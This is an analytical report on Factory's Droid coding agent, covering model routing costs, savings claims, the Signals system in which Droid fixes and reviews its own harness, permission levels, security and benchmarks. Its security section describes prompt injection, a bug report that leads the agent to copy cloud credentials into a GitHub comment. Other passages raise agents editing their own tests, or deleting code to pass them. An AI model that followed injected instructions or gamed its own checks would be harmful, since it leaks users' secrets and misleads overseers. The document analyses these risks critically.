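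According to the analysis, the router chose between only three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the request along with recent messages and tool results, and estimated each candidate's chance of completing the task on the first attempt. Sample scores guided its estimates. Kimi's, for example, included 0.95 for building a simple server and 0.05 for writing a protocol parser in assembly language. The router then picked the cheapest model that scored at least 0.7. If none did, it picked the highest-scoring model, and if the scoring failed, it used Opus.

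Suppose Opus scores 0.92, Kimi 0.78 and MiniMax 0.71. MiniMax gets the task, although it should fail 29% of the time and Opus only 8%. MiniMax's lower price can justify the extra failures. Opus 4.7 has a multiplier of 2 and MiniMax M2.7 has a multiplier of 0.12, so if Opus redoes every task that MiniMax fails, the average cost is 0.12 + 0.29 × 2 = 0.70, about a third of the cost of starting with Opus. This calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and that someone notices every failure, and it leaves out the developer's time.

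The router normally kept its first choice for the rest of the session, but it switched to Opus if a message contained an image that the cheaper model couldn't read. To detect when a model was stuck, Droid also searched its last five messages for 17 phrases such as "let me rethink". After three matches, Droid reminded the model that it could call a tool to move the session to a stronger model. Sessions that moved to a stronger model were not moved back.

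Factory (2026) likewise said at launch that it would move struggling sessions to a more capable model. But in its documentation from that period, Factory said it chose models partly per session and partly per request, so the anonymous analysis may not describe the whole system.

By August the router could move work from an efficient model to a frontier model and back. In Singhal's flaky-test example, it switches to a frontier model to diagnose the problem, then returns to an efficient one for the edits. Repeated failed fixes make the router more likely to choose a stronger model, while steady progress usually makes it less likely to. Each time the router chooses, Factory records the state of the session, the model selected and the result, and uses these records to adjust the router's rules.

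Administrators can add rules in plain language. Factory's *Frontier performance at lower cost* gives the example of keeping login and payment code on frontier models while favoring cheaper ones for formatting. Grinberg told Sequoia that large companies did not yet have strong views about such rules and were mostly just starting to use a router.

### What switching costs

Droid resends the conversation history each turn. Providers keep a processed copy of it, called the prompt cache, and typically charge a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. The copy works only for the model that made it, so if Droid switches models, the next model has to process the whole history at full price.

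In an example with invented prices, a session has 100,000 tokens of history. The frontier model costs $5 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.50 per million tokens of cached input. A cheaper model costs $1 and $0.10.

| Cost of reading the history | Stay on the frontier model | Switch to the cheaper model | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents more |
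| Each later turn | 5 cents | 1 cent | 4 cents less |

The switch pays for itself after two more turns, when the savings reach 8 cents. The example leaves out the model's output, which would normally be cheaper too, and the surcharge that some providers add for creating a cache. Anthropic charges 25% extra for a cache that lasts five minutes, according to OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching*. At that rate, switching would cost 7.5 cents extra on the first turn, which the savings from two later turns would still just cover.

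Switching back to the frontier model can cost far more. If its cache has expired, reading the 100,000 tokens costs 50 cents instead of 5. The round trip then adds 50 cents in all, which takes 13 later turns on the cheaper model to recover. If the cache is still live, full price applies only to text added since the frontier model last ran.

In this example, switching to the cheaper model for a single turn loses money, even though its list price is 80% lower. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) derives the general rule that switching for one turn saves money only if the cheaper model's fresh price is below the stronger model's cached price. If Factory's multipliers reflect input prices, MiniMax M3 meets this condition against Opus 5 because it costs 6% as much, but Kimi K2.7 Code, at 19%, does not.

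Kumar ran 600 published coding-agent sessions through a simulated cache and found that 98.6% of input tokens came from it. Ignoring the cache made the sessions look about seven times as expensive as they were, assuming nearly perfect caching, or four times at 90% efficiency. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between sessions. Some of that relationship is unavoidable, since every turn adds to the bill, but a cheaper model can still lose its price advantage by taking more turns. Tomás Hernando Kofman, who runs the routing company Not Diamond, made a similar point to Goldman.

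Keeping the current model isn't always cheaper either, because an expensive model with caching can still cost more than a cheap one without it. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations, staying with a suitable model cost 7.3% more than choosing again each turn, even with caching.

The best time to switch is when the current model has little cache to lose. This happens when the session has sat idle and the cache has expired, or after compaction, when any model would have to read the new summary at full price. Droid can also give a separate job to a helper agent that runs on another model and doesn't need the full history, while the main agent keeps its cache.

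### Why the savings figures differ

Factory has published three main figures for how much the router saves:

| Published | Saving | What Factory measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 20–25% | Two benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.7 running the same tasks |
| Documentation, by July 2026 | 43% | Customers' work | The same work priced at top-tier model rates |
| August 2026 | 58% | Customers' sessions | The same sessions priced as if the frontier model had handled every call |

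Task difficulty explains some of the difference. Singhal says both benchmarks are harder than typical customer work, so cheap models can do fewer of the tasks.

According to *How Factory Grew Open Model Usage 2-3x in Six Months on Fireworks*, a case study by Factory supplier Fireworks AI, about a third of customers' tasks need the latest frontier model, a third suit the cheapest models, and a third fall in between. Kimi K2.7 runs a task at about 20% of frontier cost and MiniMax at about 6%. If every task would cost the same on the frontier model, sending the middle third to Kimi and the easiest third to MiniMax would cut the bill to (100 + 20 + 6) ÷ 300, or 42% of the original, a saving of 58%. If hard tasks cost three times as much as the others, the saving would be 35%. A change in the mix of work could therefore change the saving by more than 20 percentage points with the same router.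 The 35% exactly matches Factory's August figure, probably by coincidence, and Fireworks reports savings of 30–40% per average task.

The June and August figures also use different baselines. The June figure compares two sets of real runs. For the August figure, Factory repriced the tokens used in routed sessions at the frontier model's rate, but the frontier model might have needed fewer tokens. Suppose a cheap model uses a million tokens at $1 per million, and a frontier model at $5 per million would have used half as many. Repricing gives a saving of 80% ($1 instead of $5), but the true saving is 60% ($1 instead of $2.50). If the frontier model would have used more tokens, repricing would understate the saving. The benchmark figures avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of what routing itself saves, though only on unusually hard work.

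Singhal doesn't name the frontier model in the August baseline, and the size of the savings depends on which model it was. A session run entirely on Kimi K2.7 Code would save 81% against Opus 5 but about 90% against Fable 5.1. One of Singhal's examples, a 166-turn session that stayed on an efficient model throughout, saved 81%, which suggests that the baseline was a model priced like Opus. Factory also hasn't explained the rise from 43% to 58%. Better routing rules, cheaper models and easier work could each have contributed.

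The production figures also assume that customers would otherwise have used a frontier model for everything. A company whose developers already switch to cheaper models for simple jobs would save less.

Singhal reports that the median session saved 76%, well above the overall 58%. This happens when expensive sessions save less than cheap ones. If nine sessions that would have cost $10 each save 76%, and a tenth that would have cost $90 saves 40%, the total saving is 58%. Missions, which are long, saved 37.8%. The overall figure is more useful than the median for planning a budget, though customers who mostly run Missions should expect to save less. Some sessions save nothing, such as a database setup in another of Singhal's examples that stayed on the frontier model for all 67 turns.

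Grinberg told Sequoia that Factory passes the savings from routing on to its customers. Cursor, a rival coding tool, charges a fixed price for its automatic mode and keeps any savings, according to Gergely.

### Where quality drops

Singhal reports that routed sessions did as well as sessions fixed to a frontier model on eight measures, including task completion, test failures and whether users accepted the result. Routed sessions were also faster, with a median of 49 seconds per turn compared with 81. Singhal acknowledges that differences between customers and tasks make such comparisons imperfect. If developers tend to pick a frontier model by hand for their hardest work, routing could be lowering quality even though completion rates are equal.

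The benchmarks give a fairer comparison because both sides attempt the same tasks. Factory tested a range of settings, from using a frontier model for everything to shifting as much work as possible to cheaper models. The table shows the default and the most aggressive setting on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and Legacy-Bench, which covers older software. All figures are percentages of Opus 4.7's result. Factory published the cost per success for the default setting, and the figure for the most aggressive setting is its cost divided by its pass rate.

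| Benchmark and setting | Cost | Pass rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, default | 80% | 99% | 80.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, most aggressive | 56% | 81% | 69% |
| Legacy-Bench, default | 75% | 96% | 78% |
| Legacy-Bench, most aggressive | 30% | 49% | 61% |

The results in Factory's launch post are relative to Opus 4.7, according to a note at the end, although the main text presents "81%" and "49%" as pass rates. If Opus passed 70% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, for example, the most aggressive setting would pass about 57%.

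On Terminal-Bench 2, the pass rate fell by one point over the first 20 points of savings and by another 18 over the next 24. The drop was steeper on Legacy-Bench, where the pass rate fell by four points over the first 25 points of savings and by another 47 over the next 45. This supports Factory's decision to stop where it did.

The aggressive setting would do better than the default on cost per success, the measure Factory uses to defend the default. That measure includes the cost of failed attempts but not the cost of finishing the failed tasks. Suppose that Opus can do every task, that each costs the same, and that Opus reruns the ones the cheaper models failed. The aggressive setting's total cost would then rise to 75% of Opus's cost on Terminal-Bench 2 and 81% on Legacy-Bench, close to the default's 80% and 75%. Customers would save little or nothing by choosing the aggressive setting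 over the default, and would often have to wait for a second attempt.

### Harness or gateway?

Many companies send requests from all their AI applications through a gateway, a central service that controls access and forwards each request to a provider. A gateway can also choose the model, which Singhal concedes is simpler for the company because one service covers every application. But Singhal argues that for agents, the harness should choose the model, and that only the harness can determine when switching models is worth losing the cache.

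To support this, Singhal calculated what Factory's routed sessions would have cost without caching. By turns 6 to 20, they would already have cost more than using the frontier model throughout with its cache intact. At turns 61 to 150, they would have cost 2.12 times as much. Factory's actual routing cost 0.19 to 0.28 times that frontier-model baseline.

That is a worst case for gateways, since many preserve caches. OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, sends later requests in a conversation to the same provider, and its automatic router also keeps the same model. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a router that estimates how much of the history each candidate model still has cached, including models used several turns earlier. The router needs only token counts and list prices to calculate the cost of a switch, and a gateway can have both.

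LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* gives direct evidence against Singhal's claim, though LiteLLM sells a gateway and has as much at stake as Factory. Sessions on its gateway returned to an earlier model 4,684 times, and 97.4% of those returns came within the cache's five-minute life. LiteLLM also reports that routing with caching was 37–69% cheaper than keeping one frontier model with caching. The 69% figure comes from a simulation of ordinary chats. Lo's *Cut 69% Costs Stacking Auto-Routing on Prompt Caching* puts the typical cached history for such chats at about 1,700 tokens, compared with about 190,000 for agent traffic on LiteLLM's gateway. The 37.4% saving across 95 real agent sessions is therefore the relevant figure for Droid.

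LiteLLM agrees with Factory that ignoring the cache is expensive. It found that routing between models without caching costs about four times as much as using one model with caching.

Gateways can also follow a task's progress to some extent. Nvidia's *Stage-Router Routing* describes a method that uses tool results and signs of progress to choose between a capable model and an efficient one. The method is part of Switchyard, an open-source routing library that can run inside an agent or as a separate service in front of the models, according to LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Nvidia reports that Cognition, a Factory rival, used Switchyard in its coding tool and cut the average cost on a coding benchmark by 28% while staying close to frontier performance.

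Other parts of Factory's argument are stronger. Because Droid tailors each request to one model, a gateway that substitutes another may send it the wrong instructions and editing tools. Switching to another model family can also discard encrypted reasoning that the next call would have reused. The harness can choose a model for each helper's or reviewer's job before creating any request, and test results give it a fuller record than a gateway has of whether the choice worked.

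It is still unclear whether these advantages save money, because the available results don't compare a harness router and a gateway router on the same tasks. LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* reports that its router and Opus 5 each solved 16 of 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and that the router cost 27% less. Factory's default setting saved 20% compared with an older Opus on all 89 tasks. LiteLLM's result doesn't show that gateways do better, because with only 21 tasks, one more failure would lower the pass rate by almost five points. In production, LiteLLM reports a 51.1% saving over 272,876 requests, which is between Factory's two production figures. Across the market as a whole, Goldman found companies claiming savings of up to 30% in some cases.

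On this evidence, a gateway can achieve savings similar to Factory's, and the claim that only the harness can judge whether to switch models is too strong. Factory Router also covers only Droid, so a bank whose developers use several coding agents would need another way to control spending on the rest. It could use both systems, with the gateway enforcing a list of approved models and handling outages while Droid chooses from that list. The gateway should then not override Droid's choice.

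Companies can also build this kind of routing themselves. The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs* quotes Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as saying that the company's own harnesses account for both caching and model prices.

### The growing share of open-weight models

Much of the saving depends on open-weight models being good enough for routine work. Grinberg told Sequoia that they handled less than 1% of the tokens used by Factory's customers at the start of 2026, a single-digit percentage in the first quarter, and a double-digit percentage by the time of the interview. Within Factory, where engineers have no token limits, the share was half. Fireworks reports that open-weight models' share of Factory usage grew two- to threefold in six months. That is slower than the increase Grinberg described,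 but the two figures may cover different periods or measure usage differently.

The trend extends beyond Factory. In July, open-weight models from Chinese companies were the five most used on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). For customers worried about where their code goes, Factory can send eligible work to open-weight models hosted in the United States.

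Open-weight models make up a much larger share of tokens than of spending because they cost less. If they handle 10% of tokens at a fifth of the price of frontier models, they account for about 2% of the bill. Grinberg guessed in a comment to Gergely that open-weight models were good enough for around 60% of coding work, measured by token spending. If they handled 60% of tokens at the same relative price, they would account for 23% of the bill, and the total would be 48% lower than with frontier models alone.

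This also limits how widely the 58% saving can apply. If the cheaper models cost a fifth of the frontier price, the router would have to move about 73% of the work to them to save that much. Open-weight models had only recently passed 10% of customers' tokens when Grinberg spoke, so either cheap proprietary models were doing much of the routed work, or the router was handling only part of what Factory's customers did.

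## What does "self-improving" software development mean, and who checks it?

Factory's September release put "self-improving" software development in its headline. The company has described one such system, Signals, in detail. It finds and fixes problems in Droid itself.

Factory's January post *Signals* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Droid to restructure some code. Droid finishes in 12 minutes after 45 tool calls, so ordinary usage statistics count the session as a success. They don't show that the developer spent three minutes rephrasing the request five times before Droid understood it.

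Once a day, Signals collects the previous 24 hours of sessions and drops any with fewer than 30 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reads thousands of the remaining sessions, depending on the token budget, and looks for signs of friction. These include errors, repeated rephrasing, an irritated tone, rejected tool calls and work the user undoes. The model rates the severity of each problem and describes it in general terms, without quoting the user or the code. It also records moments when users seem delighted.

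Signals groups similar problems, and if a group fits no existing friction type, the model proposes a new one. Factory discovered "context churn" this way, a pattern in which users keep adding the same file to the material Droid is working with and then removing it. It often appears minutes before users become openly frustrated.

When a pattern becomes common enough, the repair begins:

1. Signals files a ticket in Linear, a task tracker.
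2. Droid assigns the ticket to itself, writes a fix and opens a pull request.
3. Droid reviews the pull request.
4. A person approves it before it goes into Factory's code base.

Until the last step, nobody at Factory has to notice the problem, decide whether it matters or give anyone the job of fixing it.

### What the 73% figure measures

Factory's post says that 73% of issues were "auto-resolved" and that the average fix took less than four hours, but it doesn't explain how either number was measured. The same graphic lists one human approval step, so "auto-resolved" can't mean that nobody was involved. ZenML's *Self-Improving Agent Through LLM-Based Session Analysis*, an outside case study, repeats both figures but notes that Factory doesn't define "resolved" or show that the fixes reduced the friction behind the tickets.

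Suppose Signals files 100 tickets and Factory merges Droid's fixes for 73 of them. If 30 of those fixes leave users just as frustrated, Droid has solved only 43 problems, but the share of tickets closed is still 73%. *Signal*, a post by Sentry, which sells error monitoring, argues that writing a fix is easier than confirming that users no longer experience the failure.

Signals could help with that check, since it tracks friction after each release. Factory gives one result, a 30% drop in rephrasing within 48 hours of a change to how Droid handles ambiguous requests. Factory doesn't say whether Droid wrote that change. Over two days, the drop could also reflect a different mix of users or tasks.

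The 73% figure also depends on which tickets Factory counts. Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* describes that company's similar system, which has researched more than 18,000 tickets and merged more than 360 pull requests, equal to about 2% of the tickets. The lower figure doesn't show that Abnormal's agents are worse than Factory's, because many of Abnormal's tickets may need no code change and only some of its teams use automated pull requests. Factory may also be counting only the tickets that Signals considered suitable for Droid.

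The post also includes a sample daily report with inconsistent numbers. It lists 1,946 sessions, 34 of them with friction, and gives the share as 27%, but the correct share is 1.7%. The sessions came in 39 batches of about 50 each, yet a note at the bottom mentions only three batches. Since 34 is 27% of 126, the friction count may cover only a small part of the day's sessions, or the report could be a mock-up. A chart elsewhere in the post shows friction in 58% of sessions, based on a few random sessions.

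Signals misses some sessions and some errors. Its 30-step minimum excludes people who gave up early. A user who doesn't notice a bug shows no frustration, so Signals can miss serious errors in code that looked fine. ZenML adds that a model may overlook the kinds of failure it is prone to. Air-gapped customers contribute no data, because their version of Droid doesn't contact Factory.

Factory says none of its staff read users' conversations for this work. ZenML notes that this protection depends on the model reliably leaving private details out of its descriptions.

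### Who approves Droid's changes to itself

AI Council's *Recursively Self-Improving Agents as Autonomous Software Engineering* is the abstract of a 2026 conference talk by Singhal. According to the abstract, Droid "now ships its own fixes back into our codebase every day". The talk follows one fix from a user's frustration to a pull request, through regression tests (which check that existing features still work), and to the merge. The abstract lists reducing the burden of human review as a design goal and doesn't mention human approval.

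Factory's *Droid 1.0* (2026), published on October 29, describes an internal system called Agent Factory, in which agents study benchmark failures and friction in real sessions, propose changes to the harness, and test each change on every model family it affects. Factory's engineers then review the evidence and decide what ships, which suggests that Droid does not merge its own work without permission.

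That is the newest and clearest account, so people probably still approve changes to Droid. But an engineer can review test results without reading all the code behind them, and Factory doesn't say how much of that code its engineers read.

Testing on several model families helps with a problem described in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, a research paper on automating this kind of work. When a system edits its own harness, it is hard to tell which edit caused an improvement. The paper's method keeps each part of the harness in a file so changes can be traced and reversed.

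Singhal's design questions also include how to maintain quality as the agent and its tests evolve together. If Droid can edit the tests used to evaluate its work, a higher pass rate may only mean that the tests have become easier.

Some engineers want the need for review to shrink over time. In *Designing Software for Software Factories*, Shrivu argues that each reviewer's comments should go back into the system so that it stops making the same mistake. That could justify less review of familiar kinds of change. It is a weaker reason to reduce review of changes to permissions or safety checks, where a rare mistake can do a lot of damage.

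### Three meanings of "self-improving"

Companies use the term for several kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Does Factory do this? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and tools | Changing how Droid handles a tool that takes too long | Yes |
| The product's code | Fixing a customer's application after an alert | Yes |
| The underlying model | Using a model to help train a better one | Not for the main models that run Droid |

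For Factory's own product, the first two overlap. Droid's harness is software that Factory sells, so when Droid fixes the harness's timeout handling, it improves both the product and the tools it will use for its next repair. For a customer, they are separate. Fixing a bug in a bank's payment page improves the page but doesn't make Droid better at programming. Adding the bug's cause to a runbook could help Droid with the next incident.

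Grinberg and Reyes had this kind of shared knowledge in mind when they described self-improvement for customers in June. In their account of the software factory, a security finding informs later code reviews, and an incident record links the incident to the pull request that caused it. Factory Router also changes the harness when it uses past results to adjust its rules.

Factory does train some models, but they are small and do narrow jobs. *Droid Shield 2.0* (Sima, 2026) describes two that help detect passwords and other secrets in code. Factory made them by fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model, which means training it further for this task. The training examples came from a public dataset, and Sima says that real sessions are never used as examples. That statement covers only these two models, and Amplifying lists Factory's general policy on training with customers' code as unknown.

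Recursive self-improvement usually means that AI labs use their models to help build the next generation, which may then be better at AI research. Labs also use AI for ordinary repairs. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes to its API, the service through which other software uses its models. Engineers there estimated that the work would have taken four years without AI.

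Factory also calls Signals recursive self-improvement. This is true in a limited sense, because a better harness may help Droid write the next fix. But Factory has to wait for its suppliers to improve the main models, and it has published no evidence that its own improvements are speeding up. The 73% is a single figure from January. Monthly figures showing that Droid resolved more issues, or that engineers rejected fewer fixes, would be useful evidence.

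Some of the best improvements also come from outside the company. Factory says the largest change behind Droid 1.0's results was letting the model write a short program that calls many tools at once. In its example, 15 tool calls took ten model calls and 56.8 seconds with the old method, but five model calls and 41.6 seconds with the new one. Factory credits the idea to a 2024 research paper and to earlier products from Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its agents didn't invent the feature, though they may have helped test and refine it.

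### The "dark factory" forecast

A dark factory is a plant so automated that it can run with the lights off. Grinberg told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that software development was heading the same way. He expects 90% of coding tokens to be "asynchronous" within 12 to 24 months, meaning that agents will use them on work that no person started. For example, an agent might notice a customer's complaint and draft a fix. Grinberg said much of the current use of coding agents would stop if everyone called in sick.

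Because the forecast is about tokens, it could come true while people still start most jobs. If an automatic job uses 20 times as many tokens as one started by a person, automatic jobs would use 90% of tokens while making up only 31% of jobs. If it uses 100 times as many, they would make up 8% of jobs.

Grinberg gave no figure for the present share, so it is hard to judge how large a change he expects. Factory already offers some of this work as scheduled jobs, such as a weekly search for exposed secrets and outdated components that opens a pull request with the fixes. Companies could add many more jobs like this without much change in how their developers work.

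There are reasons to discount the forecast. Factory charges by usage, so it earns more if agents run all day. Grinberg has also been two years early before, and large companies may again change their habits and approval rules more slowly than he expects.

Work that starts without a person may still need a person's approval before it ships. Factory encourages customers to track an "autonomy ratio", the share of merged work that agents complete from start to finish with "no human touch". Factory doesn't say whether approving a pull request counts as human touch. If it does, a company that requires human approval for everything would always score zero.

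Some companies have already removed human code review. One is StrongDM, whose *Factory* (an unrelated project with the same name) generates production code from written specifications. Its engineers concentrate on the specifications and on correcting the system that produces the code.

That makes the tests very important. Grinberg warned that an agent told to fix code may delete it and still pass the tests if nobody wrote a test for what the code was supposed to do. The validators in Missions have a similar weakness because they depend on a good description of the finished software.

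### What Droid can do without asking

Approving a pull request doesn't protect against what an agent does while preparing it. By then, a bad command may already have deleted a database. Droid's autonomy level covers that stage. Factory's *Autonomy Level* describes four settings:

| Setting | What Droid can do without approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Read files and run commands from an approved list | List the contents of a folder |
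| Low | Also edit files and run low-risk commands | Create a file |
| Medium | Also make changes that Factory considers reversible | Install a software package |
| High | Also take high-risk actions, unless a safety check requires approval | Change the structure of a database |

Some of the "reversible" actions at Medium can't always be fully undone. Uninstalling a package removes its files, but many packages run code during installation, and a malicious one could steal a password before anyone removes it.

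The same documentation lists uploading changes to a shared repository as an example of work for High, but Droid has treated ordinary uploads as medium risk since November. A company that limited its developers to Medium so that Droid would ask before each upload may need another rule.

Users can also loosen the controls without meaning to. If Droid asks to install a package and the user chooses to always allow it, Droid raises the session's autonomy level to Medium, which lets it take other medium-risk actions without asking.

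Even at High, Droid asks before running any command on a list of dangerous commands, such as those that wipe a disk. Companies can add to the list and set a maximum autonomy level for all their developers. A company that sets the maximum at Medium can't use Missions, because the planning agent requires either High or a setting that skips every permission check. Factory says to use that setting only in an isolated environment.

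For sensitive work, Factory's *Interaction Modes* recommends Spec Mode, in which Droid can read the code and propose a plan but is not supposed to change anything until the user approves. This approval is a useful check on the general approach, but a plan to "update the login tests" could still lead to a bad edit, so someone also needs to check the result.

Factory can send to a customer's monitoring system details of sessions, code edits, tool calls and errors, sorted by team and user. It also offers audit events for administrators. These records can help a company work out what an agent did and who was responsible, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

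### Malicious text and leaked secrets

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, including bug reports, web pages and comments in code. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. For example, the attacker might file a bug report with instructions to find the company's passwords and send them to a website. The model receives both the report and the user's request as text, and can mistake the attacker's instructions for part of the job.

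Software factories increase this risk because a stranger's complaint can start the work. An agent that can read private files, receive text from outsiders and connect to the internet has everything it needs to leak a secret. SecurityWeek reported a related flaw in another coding agent, which loaded settings from a project folder and could have exposed credentials to attackers.

Agent Safehouse's *Droid (Factory CLI)* (2026) reviewed Factory's public documentation in February and found no built-in isolation enforced by the operating system. Droid itself limited its edits to the project folder, so the protection depended on Droid working correctly.

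Factory has since introduced an optional sandbox as a private preview. According to Factory's *Sandbox*, the operating system limits the shell commands that Droid runs. By default, these commands can write only to the project folder and connect only to Factory's own domains. They can read any file the customer hasn't blocked, including files that contain passwords.

Suppose a developer gives Droid access to GitHub but forgets to block the folder that holds the company's cloud credentials. A malicious bug report could lead Droid to copy a credential into a GitHub comment, because the sandbox's rules allow it both to read the folder and to post on GitHub. Factory acknowledges that any permitted website can be used to leak data, and recommends running untrusted code in a separate container or virtual machine.

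Large customers can also buy a service from Palo Alto Networks that checks prompts for malicious instructions before they reach the model. It may catch some attacks, but only ones it recognizes, whereas blocking access to a password file works however the attacker words the request.

Droid Shield protects against a more ordinary mistake, in which an agent puts a password or access key in code and uploads it. Factory's *Droid Shield* explains that the scanner looks for text with the format and randomness of a known kind of secret. If it finds any, it blocks Droid from saving or uploading the change. Factory's *Droid Shield* also notes that the scanner doesn't check changes that developers upload with their own tools. The scanner also doesn't stop an agent from sending a secret through a web request.

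Sima says the scanner misses secrets in unfamiliar formats and raises false alarms, which lead users to ignore it. Droid Shield 2.0, another private preview, adds two models, one for each problem.

The model that looks for missed secrets caught 87.8% of them in Factory's test and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless lines. The test contained equal numbers of secrets and harmless lines, but secrets are much rarer in real code. If one line in 1,000 contained a secret, the model would catch 88 of the 100 secrets in 100,000 lines and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in 80 would be correct. Factory shows the model only lines that already look suspicious, so the share of correct warnings should be higher in practice, but Sima doesn't report it.

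The other model classifies alarms from the original scanner as real or false. It was tested on 430 alarms, 90 of them for real secrets. It cleared about 227 of the 340 false alarms, but also about 13 of the real secrets, all of which the original scanner would have blocked. Customers should know before turning the feature on that it reduces interruptions but can also let passwords leak.

### Documented incidents

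In October 2025, attackers abused Factory's service through tens of thousands of fake organizations, according to Factory's *The Droid Wars* (2025). They were trying to use the platform as one part of a worldwide network for unauthorized access to AI models. The attackers used coding agents to build their systems and adapt them as Factory responded. Factory says it detected and disrupted the operation over several days.

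The attackers misused Factory's service, and the post doesn't describe a Droid damaging a customer's code. Autonomy settings would have done little to stop the attackers, because they controlled the accounts and could choose the settings. Factory had to identify the fake customers instead.

In February, Agent Safehouse found no known vulnerabilities listed in Factory's documentation. That is weak evidence of safety, since Droid's code is closed and companies don't normally list flaws in product documentation. Factory's release notes do show past gaps in its controls. In early December, the company fixed flaws that let nested commands run without approval and let Droid read private Slack threads.

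### How many changes does someone review?

Sima writes that Droids produce code at a volume "that no human reviewer can completely monitor". Public GitHub data gives some idea of how much gets reviewed. In Amplifying's data on Factory's hosted workflow, 65.7% of merged pull requests had no recorded review. Users merged 105 of 140 pull requests (75%) over eight weeks from September to November 2026. If both figures cover the same pull requests, 69 of the 105 had no recorded review.

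The actual number of unchecked changes could be lower, if people reviewed some without recording it, or higher, if bots wrote some of the recorded reviews. The latest sample also comes from only nine people, so one or two of them could have a large effect on the result.

The data excludes private repositories, where large companies often require approval. It also excludes command-line work with Droid, unless Droid opens the pull request through Factory's hosted workflow. Amplifying gives no comparable figure for human programmers on similar projects, so it is unclear whether Droid's users review less than other programmers do.

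A recorded approval doesn't prove careful review, either. In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, an employee describes approving an agent's pull request after barely looking at the code, which GitHub would still record as a human approval. The change removed an unwanted experiment and seemed low-risk, and the whole job took five minutes of the employee's time.

Abnormal requires a person to approve every production change. In the case it describes, an engineer marked the agent's pull request as ready at 12:38 and approved it at 12:40. A second engineer approved it almost an hour later. Two minutes may have been enough for the first review, since the change affected only two files and the engineer could have read it beforehand. A company whose agents write thousands of changes a week would need to know how often reviewers reject or correct them, and how many approved changes later cause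 problems. Factory has published neither figure for the fixes Droid makes to itself.

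## Do the agents work as well as Factory says?

When Factory announced its Series B in September 2025, it said customers using Droids delivered features 31 times faster, moved old software to new systems in 96.1% less time, and resolved urgent faults in 95.8% less time.

Factory didn't explain how it arrived at any of these figures, including how many customers or projects they covered, whether they were averages or best cases, or what it compared Droid's times with. SiliconANGLE's *Factory unleashes Droids software agents with $50M in fresh funding* (2025) repeated the numbers but attributed them to the company. A customer's records of similar projects from before it used Droid would be a reasonable baseline. An estimate of how long a migration would have taken without Droid is much weaker, because nobody did the work that way.

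The speedup also depends on which part of the work Factory timed. Suppose a feature needs 31 hours of programming and 80 hours of design, waiting and review. If Droid does the programming in one hour, that step is 31 times faster, but the feature still takes 81 hours instead of 111, which is only 1.4 times faster.

The 96.1% cut in migration time is hard to reconcile with what Factory advertised a few months earlier. In May 2025 it offered to finish a four-month migration in two weeks, a cut of just under 90%. A 96.1% cut would reduce those four months to about five days. The two claims may describe different projects. Droid may also have improved over the summer, but Factory published the figures on the day of Droid's full release, so most of the results probably came from earlier versions.

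The 75% merge rate in Amplifying's public data doesn't show whether the agents work as well as Factory says either, because a merged change can still be wrong. The sample also includes changes to Factory's own code.

### Terminal-Bench

A benchmark at least gives every agent the same work. Terminal-Bench covers jobs that developers do at the command line, such as modernizing old code, repairing a broken programming environment or training an AI model. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a timed exam. The agent gets written instructions and an isolated environment with the files and programs it needs, and works within limits on time, memory and processing power. When it stops, tests check the result. Each task also comes with a correct solution, which the maintainers can run to confirm that the task is possible.

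Droid took first place on Terminal-Bench in September 2025. Factory reported that Droid, running weaker models, beat AI labs' agents running the labs' best models. These benchmark results were much better evidence than the customer figures, because people outside Factory wrote the tasks and competitors could attempt them too.

Terminal-Bench is now mostly of historical interest. Grinberg told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that new models score around 90% on it and that Factory had stopped using it. He thinks a good benchmark lasts only three to six months before model developers optimize for it and its tasks start appearing in training data. After that, a high score may come partly from familiarity with the tasks.

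High scores also make it harder to tell agents apart. An agent that scores 90% on the 89 tasks of version 2.0 fails about nine. The margin of error on a single run at that level is about six points either way, so two agents that score 88% and 92% could easily be equally good.

Buchanan and colleagues audited version 2.0 and found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. In one, the tests rejected any solution that changed even one byte of a database file, but the instructions didn't mention this rule. Some tasks broke when an outside website or software package changed, and others allowed too little memory for a correct solution to run.

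The repaired tasks became version 2.1. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, scores shifted by up to 12 points and some agents moved by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same. Droid ranked first on an earlier version, so the audit doesn't directly undermine that result, but it does show that a lead of a few points on such a test can depend on errors in the test.

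### Legacy-Bench

In April 2026 Factory published a harder test of its own, *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026). It gives agents hundreds of tasks in old programming languages that banks, insurers and telephone companies still depend on. COBOL, a business language from around 1960, accounts for 46% of the tasks and Java 7 for 32%. In one task, the agent must repair four parts of a COBOL program that calculates rental charges for railroad cars, write a fifth part, and produce three files with every character in the right position. Tests the agent can't see then check its work.

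Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026) lists results for 12 combinations of model and agent. Four models ran both in Droid and in their maker's own agent:

| Model | Pass rate in Droid | Pass rate in its maker's agent | Droid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.5% | 39.4% (Codex) | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.7% | 40.1% (Codex) | 0.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7% | 36.0% (Gemini CLI) | 2.7 points |
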